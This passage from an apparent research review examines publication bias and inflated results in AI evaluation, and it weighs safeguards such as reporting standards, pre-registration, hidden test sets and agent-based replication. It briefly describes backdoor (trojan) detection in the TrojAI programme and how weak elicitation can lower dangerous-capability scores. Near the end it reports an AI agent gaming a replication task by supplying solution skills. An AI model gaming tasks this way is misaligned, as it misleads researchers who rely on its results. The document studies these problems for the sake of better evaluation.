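|---|---|---|
| Broadly confirm the original lead | 20 | 0.07 |
| Find little or no lead | 40 | 0.01 |
| All | 60 | 0.03 |

If re-testers left half of their confirming results unpublished, 20 re-tests with an average lead of 0.07 are missing. Including them brings the average lead to (40 × 0.07 + 40 × 0.01) / 80, or 0.04. If the introducing papers for the missing pairs also reported an average lead of 0.08, the inflation falls from 0.05 to 0.04. The published re-tests alone would then overstate the bias by a quarter, though most of the inflation they showed would remain after the correction.

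A great many results would have to be missing to change the conclusion. If re-testers had published only one in five confirming results, the real advantage would be about 0.053 and the inflation 0.027. Missing results can also make the inflation look too small. If half of the disappointing results were missing, the real advantage would be 0.022 and the inflation 0.058.

Researchers can also try to correct for missing results statistically. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) models how a classifier's accuracy should rise with the amount of data, and estimates how much overfitting and selective publication have distorted the reported figures. On data from digital health, the corrected accuracies differed from the reported ones. This approach takes far fewer resources than new experiments, but it needs many published results and a correct model of how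 the bias works. It also corrects only the scores themselves, not a method's reported lead over other methods.

### Choosing an outcome measure

The results could also depend heavily on how the researchers measure a lead. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, re-tested 274 claims and found that the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent across 13 definitions of a successful replication. A study of AI evaluation methods should therefore fix its main measure in advance.

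The win rate is the easiest measure to collect, because it requires only a record of which method did better, but it depends on how noisy the tests are. With the standard error of 0.02 used above, a method with a true lead of 0.08 wins almost every time and one with a true lead of 0.03 wins 86 per cent of the time. With an eighth as many test answers, those rates fall to 84 and 65 per cent. The gap between the two win rates therefore changes with the number of test answers, even when the inflation stays the same.

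Win rates can also vary with the size of the comparison. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examines papers on methods for choosing which variables a classifier should use. New methods' win rates ranged from 33.3 to 100 per cent and tended to be lower in papers with more data sets or more competing methods. Neutral studies are often larger than the papers that introduce new methods, so this difference in size may explain some of the difference in win rates.

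A difference in AUROC measures the size of the lead and doesn't depend on a threshold. The relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR) from medical research could also be used. It would take the ratio of the new method's diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) to the old method's in papers that introduce a new method, and divide it by the same ratio in neutral comparisons. The table applies both measures to the invented example, assuming that detector scores are normally distributed with equal spread and that every detector uses its best threshold.

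| Old method's AUROC | Leads in AUROC | DOR ratio, introducing papers | DOR ratio, neutral comparisons | RDOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08 and 0.03 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 and 0.03 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The inflation in AUROC is 0.05 in both rows, but the RDOR is nearly three times as high in the second. Some of this difference is justified, because raising the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88 removes two-fifths of the cases in which a detector ranks an honest answer above a lie, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 removes four-fifths. But a few nearly perfect detectors could dominate an average RDOR, and the DOR is infinite for a detector that makes no errors on a small test set.

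The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) depends on the threshold, and this dependence is useful when a paper recommends a threshold. For detectors, the difference in AUROC is probably the best main measure, with balanced accuracy at the published threshold reported next to it.

Many papers won't provide either figure. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 157 headline improvements on benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. Of these, 60 used a scale that could be converted to a common 0 to 5 range, 53 were win rates, and 44 used scales with no clear conversion. The median improvement among the 60 was 0.28 points, smaller than the measurement error the paper estimated for any benchmark it tested. Leaving out papers whose scales are hard to convert would be acceptable only if their improvements are exaggerated about as much as the rest, so win rates would still be useful as a second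 measure that covers nearly every paper.

Benchmarks would need a separate analysis, because their creators don't usually claim a higher AUROC than older benchmarks have. Researchers could instead compare the creators' estimate, at release, of the share of faulty problems with the share found in a later audit. For FrontierMath, the estimate was 7 per cent and the audit found 42 per cent.

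## Which safeguards reduce the bias?

Researchers can try to reduce the bias without first estimating its size across the field. The main safeguards address different causes of it, and none addresses them all.

| Safeguard | Mainly works against | Does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting standard | Favourable choices that readers can't see | The choices themselves |
| Pre-registration | Picking metrics, data sets or thresholds after seeing results | Weak rivals, easy test sets |
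| Hidden test set run by outsiders | Tuning on the test data | Unrealistic test data |
| Access to code, data and models | Errors in code and labels | Anything that nobody checks |
| Replication by AI agents | The cost of re-tests | Mistakes by the agents |

### Reporting standards

A reporting standard is a checklist of details that every paper of a certain kind should give. Medicine has had one for diagnostic tests since 2003, when researchers and journal editors published STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy. Its items include how a study recruited its patients and whether the people who made the final diagnosis knew the test result, both of which can inflate a test's measured accuracy.

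STARD seems to have helped a little. In 2015 Korevaar and colleagues checked articles from 12 medical journals against its original 25 items. The average article reported 11.9 items in 2000, 13.6 in 2004 and 15.3 in 2012, so nine years after STARD appeared, the average article still left out almost ten. Some of the rise might have happened without STARD, and fuller reporting doesn't show that the accuracy figures became less biased.

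McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a similar standard for AI developers' reports on whether their models could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. For a typical benchmark, 22 or 23 questions apply, covering the exact model version, the number of test runs, the uncertainty in the scores and whether anyone compared an automated grader with other graders. The questions also cover what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion and whether the developer registered this in advance.

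Developers usually hope for a low score on these tests because it makes the model look safer, and a half-hearted attempt to draw out the model's abilities lowers the score. STREAM therefore recommends reporting how the evaluators prompted or adapted the model and which safeguards were active.

Small changes to a test matter too. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a published benchmark about laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. The open-ended version may well be a better test, but as McCaslin and colleagues point out, outsiders can't follow such a change unless the report documents it well.

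STREAM is fairly easy to adopt. It comes with a three-page template, and developers can withhold hazardous details if they show them to an independent body and publish a statement from it. But it covers the reporting of tests, not their quality, and even a detailed report may not allow replication if the model or the questions are private. Its summary checklist also has no item for how many versions of a test the developer tried, which readers need to know to judge how much selection inflated or lowered the score. McCaslin and colleagues provide worked examples of good reporting, but no evidence that the standard changes what developers report.

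### Pre-registration

Pre-registration removes some of researchers' choices by having them publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect results. Readers can then tell if the researchers later switch to a more flattering metric or data set. Pre-registration is still rare in AI safety, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is an unusually detailed example.

Gringras tested whether models' scores on safety benchmarks change when developers wrap the models in a scaffold, which is software that organises several calls to a model, for instance by splitting up a task. The study compared six models with and without three kinds of scaffold on four benchmarks, using 60,112 responses. The registered plan set out the hypotheses, the main statistical model and the scoring rules in advance, and specified that differences within two percentage points would count as negligible.

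The scoring rule greatly affected the results on one benchmark, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The plan was to have an LLM judge classify the replies, but an earlier version of Gringras's paper instead used a rule that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 responses. Gringras later returned to the judge and found that the phrase rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

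Registration made the departure visible, though it didn't prevent it. It also settled which method should count, regardless of which gave the more interesting results. It couldn't establish that the judge's labels were right. In a small check, another language model agreed with them only moderately on this benchmark (a kappa of 0.49).

Registration also keeps failed predictions visible. Gringras had predicted that scaffolds would make no difference on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But a scaffold that splits each question into parts cut the share of correct answers from 83.5 to 64.2 per cent. The model calls that handled the parts rarely included the multiple-choice options, which probably explains some of the drop. Gringras counts only one of four such benchmark-specific predictions as confirmed.

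Another experiment shows that the question format can change which model scores higher. Gringras fixed its design before collecting the data but treats it as exploratory. Five models answered 70 questions in which the user had strong opinions, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The table shows, for two of the models, the percentage of answers that did not simply side with the user.

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
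|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |

GPT-5.2 leads by 15 points in one format and trails by 15 in the other. The formats had different graders, so question wording may not fully explain the reversal. Someone who chose the format after seeing these results could truthfully report a large lead for either model.

Researchers can also run many reasonable analyses and report all of them. In one study's main analysis, a scaffold in which the model criticises its own draft lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points, but 74.2 per cent of 384 alternative analyses showed a significant improvement. The harm from splitting up questions was much more robust and was significant in all 18 main variations.

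Preregistration takes planning time and leaves researchers somewhat less flexibility. Gringras found that the questions registered as a test of sycophancy actually tested facts about AI, and had to register a replacement. The paper logs nine changes to the plan. Gringras has since brought four of them back into line with it, but the others include a different main statistical model and a sixth language model.

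This is one study by one author, and it compares scaffolds instead of introducing a detector. It illustrates how pre-registration works but can't show how much bias the practice removes. A plan for testing a new detector would also need to name the older detectors and state how much tuning each one gets. Otherwise a team could follow its plan exactly and still win only because the older detectors were poorly tuned. Pre-registration is most useful for a final test, because developers need to be free to change a method while building it.

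### Hidden test sets

Challenge-based assessment tests methods on data the teams have never seen, so they can't tune their methods to it. An outside organiser prepares the test, keeps the answers secret and scores every team's entry in the same way.

Cancer researchers have used such challenges to compare programs that find mutations in tumour DNA. In one, the ICGC-TCGA DREAM Somatic Mutation Calling Challenge, the organisers planted known mutations in sequencing data to create three artificial tumours. They analysed 248 entries and found that a combination of programs beat the best single one on all three. The design also deals with a weakness of neutral comparisons, in which outsiders may run a method badly, because developers run their own methods but don't control the test. However, the test is less realistic, since planted mutations may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

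The US government's TrojAI programme, which began in 2019, applied the same idea to tampered AI models. A trojan is a hidden behaviour planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. For example, a sticker on a road sign might make a model misread the sign. NIST prepared collections of clean and tampered models and gave research teams some labelled examples. The teams submitted detectors as software, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen.

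The organisers had tampered with the models themselves, so they had much better labels than researchers have for lies. The two main approaches to detection were analysing a model's weights directly and searching for an input that acts as a trigger. The programme also found "natural trojans", patterns that cause similar errors in models nobody had tampered with. A detector that flags such a model is scored as wrong even though it has found a real weakness.

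Good results in this kind of challenge apply to models made much like the examples, but a real attacker might work differently.

Repeated entries can also make a hidden test set less effective. If a team enters many versions of a detector, its best score will tend to be too high, even though the team never sees the test data. Organisers can limit entries and use a second hidden set for the final ranking, but the second set requires them to prepare more data.

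Secrecy also makes faults in the test harder to find. Most FrontierMath problems are private, so few outsiders could have noticed how many were faulty. An organiser could reduce this risk by having a separate team check the answers before the challenge and by publishing the test set afterwards.

### Access for people who want to re-test

Re-testers found the threshold error in the lie-detecting probe because its developers had released their code. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, make some form of access compulsory. The rule would cover papers that claim a highly capable model is safe enough, below some danger threshold or adequately protected. Authors would list each such claim and choose one of three levels of disclosure.

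| Level | When it applies | What authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, grading rules, data or substitutes, model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | The evidence, with a confidential panel or auditors, plus a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
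| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

The most useful idea in the proposal, in the last row, is that authors may keep their evidence secret but then can't use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

One objection is that some tests are dangerous to share. A set of questions that measures whether a model can help build a biological weapon might also help someone build one. The controlled level is a reasonable answer in principle, and Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine sensitive material in confidence. But it requires secure computers and legal agreements that NeurIPS doesn't have. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose starting with a checklist in the first year, then testing confidential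 review on at most five papers a year. Government institutes and independent evaluators would host the reviews.

The checklist would take most authors minutes, but those making safety claims might need several hours. Confidential review would take far more effort, because a full panel has five to seven members and few people have the necessary expertise. Many of them have worked with the companies concerned. The proposal would exclude anyone who had collaborated with the authors in the past five years, which would make the panel more independent but harder to fill.

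Companies could also avoid the rules by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to share evidence even in confidence. The first point is a guess about incentives, and it may not hold for a company that can already get plenty of attention for its own reports.

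Nobody has tried the confidential review scheme, so there is no evidence that it would reduce bias. It would also miss many of the papers where bias has turned up, because it applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or to papers that test for certain dangerous capabilities. A paper introducing a hallucination detector for a small open model would usually not be covered. A panel that reads the prompts and grading rules could spot a faulty answer key, but it would have to run new tests to find out whether the result holds on other data.

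### What AI companies have promised

An AI company's safety framework is its public policy for identifying and limiting severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the frameworks largely lacked mechanisms for independent oversight. A company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would score only 54 per cent overall.

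These scores measure companies' written commitments, not what they do, and scoring involves judgement. Some companies have revised their policies since then. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic's policy of April 2026 commits it to publishing risk reports with few redactions and giving private versions to external reviewers. OpenAI's reports on its models describe tests by outside evaluators, including the US and UK government institutes.

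Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, received more outside scrutiny than most models. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. But Anthropic redacted important sections of the risk assessment and relied heavily on internal methods, so other researchers could not reproduce the safety claims.

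Reading a company's evidence and running separate tests are both valuable, but neither replicates the company's own evaluation. To do that, outsiders would need the original test materials, access to the same model version and permission to publish whatever they found. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to holding them to account. The later commitments described here improve on that, but they still mostly let companies choose what to share.

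### Replication by AI agents

Re-tests would be more common if they were cheaper. Falck and colleagues used their set of figure-replication tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small language model that directs a much larger coding model. Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, working as coding agents, on 73 per cent of the machine-learning tasks it had trained on and on 60 per cent of new tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

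These percentages are win rates against other agents, not the share of papers that Faraday replicated. An agent can win a comparison with a poor replication if the other attempts are worse.

An automated grader scored all the agents in the comparison, and Falck and colleagues had used scores from the same grader to train Faraday. The other agents had no such training, although the team spent 24 rounds improving the instructions for one of them. Some of Faraday's lead may therefore come from learning what this grader scores highly.

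The checks against human experts are encouraging but limited. In 41 comparisons, experts ranked Faraday's work above both rivals 29 times. But the team had chosen only cases where the grader already put Faraday clearly ahead, so the result doesn't show that experts prefer Faraday in general. On ten tasks chosen because two versions of the grader disagreed, the rank correlation between the main grader and the experts was only 0.19. The experts didn't agree much with each other either (0.30).

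Falck and colleagues warn against treating a failed replication as evidence of a fundamental problem with the original paper. Faraday failed to replicate several results that they were confident were sound. An effect that appears at full scale may also disappear in the smaller experiments that agents like Faraday often run.

Successes need checking too. In one task, the agent was supposed to show that skills learned while exploring a game helped with new problems. Claude's best attempt instead supplied a ready-made library of skills, including ones that solved the problems, so the resulting figure could look right without testing the claim. Falck and colleagues mostly chose well-known papers, but they acknowledge that in a wider range, some results really won't replicate, and that they would need agents and graders that can recognise this and report it honestly.

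Human checking adds to the cost. The team paid experts £150 each time they ranked three or six attempts at a task, plus bonuses.

Even unreliable agents could help people decide which papers to examine. Suppose 80 of 100 papers are sound, and an agent reproduces 60 per cent of the sound results and, through shortcuts or luck, 20 per cent of the unsound ones. It will fail on 32 sound papers and 16 unsound ones, so a failure raises the chance that a paper is unsound from 20 to 33 per cent. That is a good reason for a person to repeat the test, but not to reject the paper. Four of the 52 papers whose results the agent reproduces are still unsound.
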